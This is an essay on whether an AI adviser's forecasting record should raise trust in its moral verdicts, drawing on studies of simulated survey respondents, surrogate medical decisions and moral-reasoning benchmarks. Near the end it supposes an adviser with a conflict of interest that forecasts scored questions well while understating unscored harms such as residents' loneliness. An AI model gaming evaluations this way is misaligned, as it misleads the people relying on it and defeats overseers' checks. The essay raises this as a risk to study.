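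Small probabilities can decide moral cases when the harm is severe. Suppose a family asks an AI adviser whether to take the car keys from a grandfather whose reactions are slowing, and they consider a stranger's death 5,000 times as bad as his loss of independence. By that weighting, they should take the keys if his chance of killing someone is above 1 in 5,000. If the adviser estimates 1 in 10,000, it would recommend letting him drive, which is the wrong advice if the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The adviser's record of predicting elections and oil prices wouldn't reveal this error. The family should ask where the estimate came from, and trust it more if it is based on accident statistics for drivers like him.

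### Premises about AI itself

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are a famous set of very hard mathematical problems. The blog lists this forecast among the forecasters' failures.

There are two common explanations for why forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. Capabilities tend to rise together, so what looks like many separate mistakes may be one piece of bad luck, in which case future forecasts could be fine. Or the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly may not work in a field that changes this fast. If so, the next forecasts will probably be too low as well. A few years of correlated results aren't enough to tell which explanation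 is right.

This affects advice that has nothing to do with computer science. A father might ask whether he ought to stop his daughter from borrowing heavily for a degree in translation. The answer depends partly on how much translation work will be left for people when she graduates. Asking several AI systems won't help much if they all make the same mistake. Telling a system to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the mistake either. The experts who spoke to the blog said the system then just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what rapid progress would imply.

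The father can ask for two recommendations, one assuming that most of the work disappears within five years and one assuming that most of it remains. If both support the degree, perhaps because his daughter would love the subject and could repay the loan from another job, he doesn't need the forecast. If only one does, he should treat the advice as depending on a guess, even if the system has predicted elections accurately.

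## How well AI systems predict human reactions

Much everyday moral advice depends on how particular people will feel. Suppose a man who plans to leave his job to finish a novel asks a friend what she thinks of the first half. She thinks it is bad and asks an AI system whether she should tell him. She probably should if he would be upset for a weekend and then grateful, but the case for telling him is much weaker if he would stop speaking to her and leave his job anyway. A doctor pressing a reluctant patient to accept treatment would like to know whether the patient will be glad of it later. A manager who wants to give parents first choice of holiday dates needs to know whether the other staff will feel wronged.

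A prediction of how the novelist will take the news can't be checked against a prediction market or a court record. Vivalt's results on economic trials are encouraging, but a model that can predict the effect of a pricing scheme may still be poor at predicting resentment.

### People expect honesty to go worse than it does

An AI system can be useful without predicting human reactions very well, because people's own predictions are often wrong. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) compared what people expect from honesty with what happens when they try it. In a field experiment, they told some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days, and others to be kind or just pay attention to how they communicated. In the laboratory, participants honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, and in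 another experiment they gave someone close to them negative feedback. According to the University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, people in all the experiments underestimated how pleasant honesty would be and how close it would bring them to others.

The woman with the bad news about the novel can't conclude that sharing it will go well. Someone who has to be honest for three days can still largely choose which subjects to raise, and may avoid the worst ones. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, add that honesty can damage a relationship when it hurts someone needlessly, as when a guest tells the host that the food is bad. Her opinion of the novel is hurtful too, but it isn't needless if he is about to give up his salary. She has to work out which kind of honesty this is, and she can't do that from the average result for honest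 conversations.

An AI system could easily make the same error as people. Language models learn from what people write, and people who dread honest conversations presumably write about them with dread. A tester could give a model the questions that participants answered before their three days, then compare its predictions with the participants' later reports. The test would need new participants, since a current model's training data probably includes text about the 2018 results.

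### Simulated participants in survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published a much larger test of AI predictions in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such an experiment, researchers might show some people an argument for a climate policy, show others nothing, and then ask everyone whether they support the policy.

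As taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* describes, the researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of invented participants, including their age, education, ethnicity, gender and politics, and had it simulate how each would respond to the material in the experiment. They then compared the simulated answers between conditions to predict the effect of each treatment.

These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the whole result. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber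 and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. It reported correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model.

A high correlation can hide large errors, though. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is twice the true effect. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but estimated their effects at around twice their real size. Human forecasters also exaggerated the effects, as taz points out.

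An exaggerated prediction could mislead the manager with the holiday rule. Suppose 27% of her staff would feel wronged by the rule, and she will drop it if the figure is above 20%. An AI system predicts that a letter explaining her reasons will lower the figure by ten points, to 17%, so she goes ahead. If the real effect is half as large, 22% of her staff feel wronged, and by her own standard she should have dropped the rule. The exaggeration would have done no harm if she had only wanted to know which of two letters to send.

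The manager could halve every prediction, but the factor of two comes from American survey experiments and may be wrong for her office. The *Nature* study also included 606 effects from a second set of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many treatments at once. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Combining the model's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone, so she should probably also ask a colleague who knows the staff.

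### What people do outside a survey

Survey experiments record what people say straight after reading something. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, instead used experiments on behaviour in ordinary life, such as donating to charity or looking for work. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers. For each conclusion, an AI model wrote two alternatives, one reversing the direction and one claiming no relationship. GPT models then read a description of the experiment and chose among the three versions, 20 times per conclusion.

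GPT-4o, the best model, was right 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but that baseline may be too low. Published conclusions usually report some effect, so a model that always ruled out "no relationship" would often have only two options left. The test also covered only the direction of each effect, and a prediction that the novelist will be "upset" is of little use without some idea of how upset.

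The model got 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time, so the 78% is an average and not its rough chance of being right on each one. Someone who asks the system the same question five times and gets the same answer may therefore be reassured by a mistake it makes nearly every time.

Users would like to know in advance which questions belong to the 18%. Chen, Hu and Lu say that the models have particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which moral advice often concerns, but their evidence is weak. None of the topics had a significant effect on accuracy by itself. Some had an effect in combination with the tone of the conclusion, positive or negative. But in the set-up that scored 78%, none of these combinations was significant at the 5% level, and all the topics and tones together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy.

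When GPT-4o answered without reasoning step by step, the combination of ethical dilemmas and tone had a significant effect, with a coefficient of −0.605. Chen, Hu and Lu take this to mean that the model avoids negative conclusions about ethical dilemmas and so gets them wrong. But they take a positive coefficient for ethnicity to mean better accuracy on positive conclusions. By the same logic, the negative coefficient for dilemmas should mean worse accuracy on positive conclusions, not negative ones.

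The topic analysis also left out 306 of the 1,261 conclusions because a content filter stopped the AI model that was labelling them. A filter is more likely to stop a text about racial discrimination than one about pension enrolment. So the models may well do worse on morally sensitive subjects, but the missing conclusions could be the ones that would have shown it.

### Simulated people agree too much

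The manager might skip the experiments and ask an AI system to answer as her whole staff would. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) describes a test of this approach on the American public. Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6 extended profiles of the people it was imitating and had it answer three surveys that real people had answered between January and April 2026. The simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. The average error was 16 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 15 for Black adults.

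The 2026 model did badly at polls while GPT-4 did well at experiments, probably because an experiment measures a difference, so errors that affect both conditions equally cancel out. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 44% support it after reading a message. A model that predicts 60% and 68% is wrong by 20 and 24 points, but it still correctly predicts that the message increases support, although it doubles the effect, as GPT-4 did. The manager's decision depends on a level, namely how many people will feel wronged, and a model's good record at predicting differences is poor evidence that it can predict levels.

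Simulated respondents also agreed with each other far more than real people do. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated Americans said that China benefits more than the United States from US-China trade. Among real Americans, 42% said so, while 24% said that both benefit equally and 10% that the United States benefits more. Strong opinions were also often missing from the simulated answers. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, 40% of real respondents answered "not at all well", compared with 3% of simulated ones.

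| Result | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more from trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| "Keeps his promises" describes Trump not at all well | 40% | 3% |
| Chose "not sure" on opinion questions that offered it | 16% | 4% |

The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026). Although Pew told the model that it was realistic for people not to know about some topics, the model chose "not sure" only a quarter as often as real people did.

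Simulations can miss the people whose reactions matter most to a moral question. If a simulated staff of 50 accepts the holiday rule almost unanimously, the manager won't learn that four childless employees who look after elderly parents would be furious. She might have changed the rule for their sake, even with the other 46 in favour. She should ask the system who would object most strongly and why, and then ask those people themselves.

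Repeating a simulation of human responses won't make it more accurate. Steffen Jahn and colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves and produced 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the simulated samples could reproduce their own results surprisingly well without reproducing the human results equally well.

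Users also cannot safely correct for known errors, because a correction that works in one setting could make predictions worse in another. Pew found especially large errors for Republicans, but Bickley reports that in the *Nature* study GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for Republican and white samples. The two studies used different models and measured different things.

### Predicting one person

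The woman with the novelist friend needs to know how a particular person would feel, rather than most people. Researchers have tried to predict individuals' reactions with "digital twins", which are AI imitations of particular people built from detailed information about them. *Science News* reported in September 2026 on a study that found these twins don't yet match the views of the people they imitate (described in Gupta 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*). *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports another test, which identified five systematic distortions in the twins.

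Training on real answers helps models predict how groups will respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better on studies not used in training. But even if a well-calibrated system correctly predicts that 70% of amateur novelists would be grateful for the truth, it can't tell the woman whether her friend is one of the other 30% unless it has information that sets him apart.

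Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a way to measure how much a model knows about a particular kind of question. They compare it with an ordinary statistical program that starts out knowing nothing and learns from real cases. If *e*(N) is the program's average error after learning from N cases, the model's equivalent sample size is

*N\* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ the model's error*

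If a model has an equivalent sample size of 500, its predictions are about as accurate as predictions based on data from 500 people. Gao and colleagues measured this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They gave a model a short description of each person, with details such as age, occupation, education and number of children, and asked it to predict something else about that person. The model's equivalent sample size was about 600 for predicting home ownership but only about 20 for predicting hourly wages.

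These are facts about people's lives, and the figures for hurt feelings may be different. But the gap is a reason not to treat "knowledge of people" as one ability. The measure would also be useful to organisations that see many similar cases. If a model's knowledge of how patients feel about an operation a year later is worth 20 cases, a hospital that has already asked 300 of its own patients should use their answers instead. The number depends on the prompt and on the program used for comparison, and a weak program would make any model look knowledgeable.

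### Patients who can't speak for themselves

Some moral decisions can depend almost entirely on predicting what someone would want. Suppose a 78-year-old woman has had a severe stroke and can't communicate. Her doctors could keep her alive with a feeding tube, but she will probably never live independently again, and she left no instructions. Under a standard called substituted judgment, the doctors and family should choose what she would have chosen. Once everyone accepts that standard, they only need to work out what she would have wanted.

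When a patient can't make medical decisions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how accurate such answers are. The studies asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical medical situations, while relatives or other representatives guessed their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

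To judge the 68%, we also need to know how much the patients' wishes varied. If 80% of people would want treatment in some situation, a stranger could be right 80% of the time by always saying yes. Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that builds on this. It would use surveys of how wishes vary with characteristics such as age and sex to estimate the chance that a particular patient would want the treatment.

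The predictor and the relatives can also be combined. Suppose surveys suggest an 80% chance that a woman like this would want the tube, but her daughter says that she wouldn't. Assume that the daughter is right 68% of the time whichever answer is true, and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the characteristics in the surveys. Among 100 such patients, 80 would want the tube, and daughters would wrongly say no for 32% of them, or about 26. The other 20 wouldn't want it, and daughters would correctly say no for 68% of them, or about 14. So when the daughter says no, the chance that her mother would want the tube is

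*26 / (26 + 14) = 65%*

The daughter's answer lowered the estimate from 80% to 65%. Whether 65% is enough depends on how much worse it is to let someone die who wanted to live than to keep someone alive who didn't, and no predictor can determine that.

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, in which a language model would learn from a patient's own writing and other records and then predict her answer. This could work for someone who wrote often about illness and dependence. For most people, the model would have to infer a view on feeding tubes from everyday emails about other subjects, and the results with digital twins are a reason for caution. Pew's results suggest another danger, because many people don't know what they would want, and a model that rarely chooses "not sure" could attribute a firm wish to them.

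Researchers can score such a model the way they scored the relatives, by comparing its guesses with the answers of people who can still speak. The most informative cases would be those where the model and the relative disagree. But all these tests use hypothetical illnesses. Someone who says at 60 that she would rather die than need a feeding tube may change her mind when she has one, and a prediction that matched her earlier answer would then be wrong about what she wants now.

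Some people would object to the predictor even if it were very accurate. Some think a patient is owed a decision that reflects her own reasons, which statistics about women her age don't provide. Others think the family should decide. A patient may also want her daughter to decide, even knowing that her daughter might guess wrong. Better forecasts won't answer these objections, because they reject or limit the idea that a prediction of the patient's choice should settle the decision.

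### Following people after the advice

Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggested judging a moral adviser by how people get on after taking its advice. For everyday dilemmas, researchers could do this with a trial much like the three-day honesty experiment. They would recruit people who face a decision, randomly assign half to discuss it with an AI system, and have the other half discuss something else. During the conversation, the system would state its predictions, for example that a friend will still be in touch a month later. The researchers would contact everyone after a month.

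A comparison group is essential because people tend to ask for advice when things are going badly, and bad patches often end on their own. Researchers also have to decide what "better" means, since claims about well-being depend partly on facts and partly on values.

Such a trial should also include the people affected by the advice. The woman may feel relieved after telling her friend what she thinks of his novel, while he feels humiliated. A survey of only the AI adviser's users would count this as a good outcome. He may also refuse to answer questions, and if the people hurt most are the least likely to reply, the survey will underestimate the harm.

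### Approval and rightness

Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that nine in ten employees will accept the holiday rule. This doesn't show that the rule is fair. To conclude that, the manager needs a further premise, such as that a rule is fair if nearly everyone affected accepts it. That premise is a value judgment, and many people would reject it, especially out of concern for the employees who don't accept the rule.

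Everyone surveyed in the Illinois trial supported the prison visits, although the trial found no benefit. A system that predicted this support would have got a perfect score, but it would have been wrong to recommend the visits on that basis, since people supported them in the belief that they worked.

People can also be wronged without ever finding out, for instance when a friend reads their diary and puts it back. A forecast that the diary's owner won't complain may be correct. Conversely, someone who loses a fair competition may feel wronged for years. An adviser that judges wrongdoing by predicted complaints will excuse secret wrongs and condemn some fair decisions.

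Approval can also change over time. The novelist may be angry today, grateful next year when he still has a salary, and bitter at 60 that he never finished the book. Even if a system predicted all three reactions correctly, the woman would still have to decide which one should count. The reluctant patient's case is harder, because the treatment may change the person who later judges it. If a drug makes people content with whatever happens to them, patients will reliably endorse having taken it, but their endorsement doesn't justify giving it to someone who refuses.

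Still, predicted approval is sometimes a strong moral reason. If the only question about a surprise party is whether the guest of honour would enjoy it, an accurate prediction nearly answers it. What the stroke patient would want matters because it is her life. But in both cases, someone first had to judge that the person's wishes should decide the question.

Advisers that get credit for approval have an incentive to produce it. A system that knows which wording will make the staff accept a rule can recommend a bad rule along with a persuasive letter. Bickley describes a test of a similar danger in the *Nature* study, in which researchers checked whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. He warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones. The manager can partly protect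 herself by asking how the staff would react to a plain description of the rule written by someone who opposes it.

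## How far a good record should raise trust in the verdict

Suppose a man's father has early dementia and lives alone, and an AI system says the son ought to move him into a care home. The deciding factual premise is that moving would make a serious fall much less likely. This needs checking, because people fall in care homes too. The evaluative premise is that preventing a fall matters more than the father's wish to stay in his own house. If the system has an excellent record of forecasting falls, the son has good reason to believe the factual premise. How much more should he trust the advice?

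A simple model gives a rough answer. Let F mean that the deciding factual premises are right, and M that the evaluative part is right. If both are right, so is the verdict. If either is wrong, the verdict may still be right by luck, and g is the chance of that. For example, the father might never have fallen at home, but he might have been so lonely there that moving was the right choice anyway. The chance of a right verdict is then

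*P(right) = P(F and M) + g × (1 − P(F and M))*

Suppose F and M are independent, P(M) is 0.6 and g is 0.3. If the son has no idea whether to believe the forecast, P(F) is 0.5. The chance that both parts are right is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the chance that the verdict is right is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.51. If the system's record raises P(F) to 0.9, the verdict's chance of being right rises to 0.68. Perfect prediction would raise it only to 0.72, because the values might still be wrong.

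These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. But the model shows that the benefit of a good record depends on how far people already trust the values:

| P(M) | Verdict if P(F) = 0.5 | Verdict if P(F) = 0.9 | Verdict if P(F) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The better forecasts should raise someone's trust in the verdict by about 25 percentage points if they think the system's values are probably sound, and by about eight if they think the values are probably wrong.

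A good record doesn't always make P(F) high, either. If a well-calibrated system gives the factual premise a 60% chance of being true, the son should set P(F) at 0.6, which gives the verdict a 0.55 chance of being right. F also requires every deciding premise to be true, so with three independent premises at 0.9 each, P(F) is 0.73 and the verdict's chance of being right is 0.61.

Using one number for g is a simplification. People with different values often agree once they know the facts, so an adviser with the wrong values and the right facts may reach the right verdict more than 30% of the time. If it does so half the time, the ceiling rises from 0.72 to 0.80. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), for example, found that most of the models it tested closely matched the majority of human annotators on which acts were acceptable, but based those verdicts on different moral grounds. Asking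 several systems might not expose this difference, because the leading models agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts, compared with 88% for the human annotators.

### When a record is also evidence about values

So far, the record has changed P(F) and left P(M) at 0.6. Ford proposes that accurate predictions earn an AI system trust in its moral judgement, which requires the record to raise P(M) as well. The record can do that only if accurate forecasts and sound values have a shared cause. The obvious candidate is careful reasoning, which includes looking for evidence against one's own view and checking whether self-interest has affected a conclusion.

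Suppose the son thinks there is a 50% chance that the system reasons carefully. A careful system has an 80% chance of earning a good record, and a careless one has a 20% chance. Once he sees a good record, the chance that the system is careful is

*0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8*

Suppose also that the evaluative part is right 70% of the time for careful systems and 50% for careless ones. P(M) was 0.60 before he saw the record and is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. With P(F) at 0.9, the verdict's chance of being right rises from 0.68 to 0.72, and the ceiling for perfect prediction rises from 0.72 to about 0.76.

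The record raises P(M) by six points because it makes careful reasoning 30 points more likely, and careful reasoning makes M 20 points more likely. If the evaluative part is right 60% of the time whether or not the system is careful, even a long record doesn't change P(M). If careful systems have worse values than careless ones, a good record should lower P(M).

The argument therefore depends on the size of that 20-point difference. Measuring it directly would require knowing which evaluative premises are right, and there is no agreed answer to that, which is the reason for looking at predictions. Researchers have had to measure substitutes, such as how often people choose the utilitarian option in a dilemma or how closely a model agrees with human judgements.

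### Do careful reasoners make better moral judgements?

Lohmar (2021) gives a philosophical argument for the link in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*. Someone who wonders how much to give to charity may spend weeks comparing similar cases, looking for bias and discussing the question with friends, because she expects her later answer to be more reliable than her first reaction. Lohmar then imagines giving an average person the advantages of a moral philosopher one at a time: more time, access to the literature and criticism from skilled colleagues. This person already knows as much about charities as the philosophers do, so if each step makes her more reliable, better factual knowledge can't explain the improvement.

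People can feel that they have improved when they have only become more confident. Lohmar replies that they can often point to a specific mistake, such as a consideration they missed or a bias in their own favour. That is a good reply for such mistakes, but it is less helpful when two people reflect carefully and still disagree about whether a father's safety outweighs his wishes.

No published study seems to have compared people's forecasting scores with the quality of their moral judgements. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) analysed people's written reasons for their predictions and found that skilled forecasters were more open-minded and expressed more uncertainty. Those habits would probably help with moral questions too, but the study didn't test that.

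A utilitarian answer to a moral dilemma, such as choosing to kill one person to save several, doesn't show that somebody reasoned carefully. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists older studies in which these answers were more common among people who enjoy thinking, have more working memory, or are good at questioning their first intuition. But its own results show that people can also give them because they care less about the victim. In *Cold or calculating?*, people who enjoyed thinking gave more counterintuitive utilitarian answers, but so did people with psychopathic traits, apparently because they lacked empathy.

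The link between reflection and utilitarian answers is also less consistent than researchers used to think. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, rushing people led to fewer utilitarian answers in some experiments, more in others, and no difference in others. Some results depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500. *Beyond Trolleyology* adds that researchers have tended to cite the studies that support the link and overlook the others.

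Even if the link were firm, the son couldn't tell from it what to conclude about M. A utilitarian would take it as evidence that careful people get moral questions right, while someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five would take it as evidence that careful people get them wrong.

### The evidence from AI models

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence from models. It compares the answers of 75 model configurations with people's answers in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models gave answers closer to people's, and the distance shrank by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in size. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer.

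But how people answer is a fact about them, so a model that gets better at predicting their answers should agree with them more, whether or not they are right. The result may be further evidence of predictive skill rather than evidence about values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found instead that more capable models differed more from people. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty, but it had few questions and a single human sample.

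Models' moral reasoning scores on *MoReBench* had correlations of only −0.245 to 0.216 with their results on tests of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because none of the other tests measured forecasting and, with 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. In some model families, the larger models scored lower on the benchmark than the smaller ones, possibly because they wrote out fewer of their reasoning steps.

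In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write the *MoReBench* criteria themselves, and weak models did about as well as strong ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of what the human criteria contained, between Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (89.0%). If noticing moral considerations took the same abilities as forecasting, the small model should have done much worse. But the test may be too easy to separate weak models from strong ones, since a long enough list of considerations will include most of the important ones.

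*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* tested how well nine models resist pressure. The models answered two-option questions and were then told that experts or most people preferred one of the options. On factual questions, the models that were more accurate to begin with were less likely to abandon a correct answer (a correlation of −0.78). On moral questions there was no such pattern (+0.03). This is weaker evidence than it seems that factual skill doesn't carry over to moral questions, because the result may reflect the moral questions more than the models. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. When answers have almost no relation to the answer key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it will probably have similar effects.

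A fluent moral argument isn't a sign of careful reasoning either. Kasat and colleagues tried to predict models' stage of moral reasoning from eight measures of their language, such as sentence length and complexity, and found no reliable predictor. But with eight measures and only 13 models, they could easily have missed one.

None of these studies supports or rules out a difference as large as 20 points. Lohmar's argument is the best reason to think that careful reasoning helps at all. Adding six points to P(M) for a good forecasting record seems generous on present evidence.

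### Choosing a method by its forecasts

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has proposed judging AI systems' philosophical reasoning by their record on questions with checkable answers. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he discussed extending AI advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including philosophy. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan in *Can AI do philosophy?* Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general theories. The developers would then trust the philosophical answers of whichever system did best on checkable questions in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.

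The plan tests advisers' methods, which is better than trusting whichever adviser has a good record. But a method may forecast well by using base rates and ignoring hunches, and there are no base rates for whether a son may overrule his father. Moral intuitions may be the only evidence on that question. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with each other, in which case a system that started with the wrong intuitions would stay wrong.

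The reply is that training might also improve the intuitions. People often care too little about the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system might not have that bias. That would help with errors everyone recognises as errors, but it is less clear that it would help with a disagreement about what a father's independence is worth. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that at least part of ethics may be specific to humans rather than something all rational beings would agree on. If so, a method could be excellent at science and still extend people's values in a direction they would reject.

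Developers could also test each method on moral questions where nearly everybody is confident of the answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. This would catch some terrible methods. But developers would again be relying partly on human moral judgement to choose the best method.

### Accurate advisers with bad aims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives a reason to doubt that predictive skill reveals anything about values. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which is close to what a forecasting record measures. A highly intelligent system could aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It would need accurate beliefs about the sand and about people who might get in its way, but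 it would not need to care about those people.

Bostrom says the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to understand those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still forecast next Tuesday's pain perfectly.

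Orthogonality is a claim only about which combinations of carefulness and values are possible. Careful systems could still have sound values more often than careless ones, say 70% of the time rather than 50%, so orthogonality doesn't refute the shared-cause argument. It does mean that the link between carefulness and sound values needs evidence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating knowledge from values is unrealistic. It argues that the two evolved together because both helped organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. That may be true, but values that help an organism survive needn't be good for anyone else. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses examples of very intelligent people to suggest that intelligence and ethics vary independently to some extent. A handful of famous people is a poor sample, but it is some evidence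 of how often the two go together.

A better reply is that today's systems learn from human writing, so they may pick up human values along with human knowledge. Bostrom allows for something similar when he says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives. But in that case, the evidence for sound values comes from how developers trained the system, not from its forecasting record. A system that was trained on the same texts but forecast badly would have had the same chance to learn good values.

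An adviser with bad aims also has a reason to earn a good record, since people who trust it will follow its advice. Suppose the company behind the son's AI system also owns care homes. The system forecasts falls accurately because a public benchmark scores those forecasts. Nobody scores its forecasts of how lonely residents will be, so it can understate their loneliness. The son sees the good record on falls and trusts the loneliness forecast too.

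The same gap can appear without any dishonesty. Developers who train a system on questions with quick answers will improve its forecasts on those questions, and may not notice if it stays poor at the rest. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing some ordinary advice to follow up without revealing the choice to the system or its developers. Here, they could interview a random sample of residents six months after the move. But secret checks give no protection where a system may identify claims that nobody will ever check, such as what would have happened to a particular resident who stayed at home.

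### Does a moral expert need the right moral theory?

A different objection is that forecasting tests the wrong kind of knowledge. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that a moral expert has to know the correct or best moral theory. He is replying to the philosopher Dien Ho, who compared ethics with physics. There are expert physicists even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible and nobody knows how to resolve the conflict. Ho concludes that there can be moral experts even if nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

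Cholbi suggests that physicists can manage without a final theory because the main test of a scientific theory is whether its predictions come true. If two theories predict the same observations, experts can use either. In ethics, the nearest thing to an observation is a judgement about a particular case, and people consult a moral expert because they disagree or are unsure about which judgement to make.

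Moral theories also have to explain why something is right. If utilitarianism is correct and implies that a doctor may sometimes grant a dying patient's request to hasten her death, the act is permissible because of its effects on people's welfare. An AI system could perfectly predict which acts people would approve of without being able to explain why any of them was right, so on Cholbi's view it would not be a moral expert.

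One reply is that the son wants the right answer, whether or not anyone can explain it, as Grundmann argued about Ramanujan. But mathematicians could check Ramanujan's results. Nobody can independently check whether the father ought to move, so the explanation matters more in his case.

Ho replies that people settle many moral disputes without mentioning a theory, because they already agree on enough. Cholbi answers that people look for an expert when that agreement doesn't settle the question. Each is right about some cases. A reliable forecaster can help the son and his father without a moral theory if they agree on what matters and are only unsure about the risk of falls. But if the son can't decide whether he may overrule his father at all, Cholbi's objection is much stronger, and a forecasting record doesn't resolve it.

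### How much the record covers on different moral views

The father's family might agree that only his health and happiness matter, and agree on how to weigh them. They are then consequentialists about this decision, with agreed values, so they can treat P(M) as 1. Raising P(F) from 0.5 to 0.9 raises their confidence in the verdict from 0.65 to 0.93, and the record covers nearly everything they were unsure about. But a family can agree to ignore an old man's wishes and be wrong to do so.

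Another family might believe that nobody may move a competent adult out of his home against his will. They need to know whether the father understands the choice and whether he has refused to go. Suppose a doctor has already assessed him and he has said no in front of witnesses, so P(F) is 0.95 before anyone asks an AI system. If P(M) is 0.6, their verdict that he should stay has a 0.70 chance of being right, and perfect knowledge of the facts would raise it only to 0.72. Even perfect forecasts of falls would not raise that chance, because this family's verdict doesn't depend on his risk of falling.

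Some people think that great enough danger overrides the father's right to stay. On their view, the forecasting record matters if his risk might be close to that level, but hardly matters if he is clearly safe. How much a forecasting record supports a verdict therefore depends partly on which moral view is correct, and the record cannot show that.

### Why a bad record counts more firmly

A bad record can limit trust in an adviser's argument without anybody having to judge its values. With g still at 0.3, the model gives these chances that the verdict is right:

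| Record on the deciding premises | Values certainly wrong | P(M) = 0.6 | Values certainly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than guessing, P(F) = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Very good, P(F) = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

If the adviser's factual record is no better than guessing, the chance that its verdict is right cannot exceed 0.65, even if its values are perfect. With a very good record, the chance can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.93, and people have to judge the adviser's values to narrow that range. Cholbi similarly argues that ignorance of the relevant facts can disqualify someone as a moral expert, but that knowing them isn't enough to qualify.

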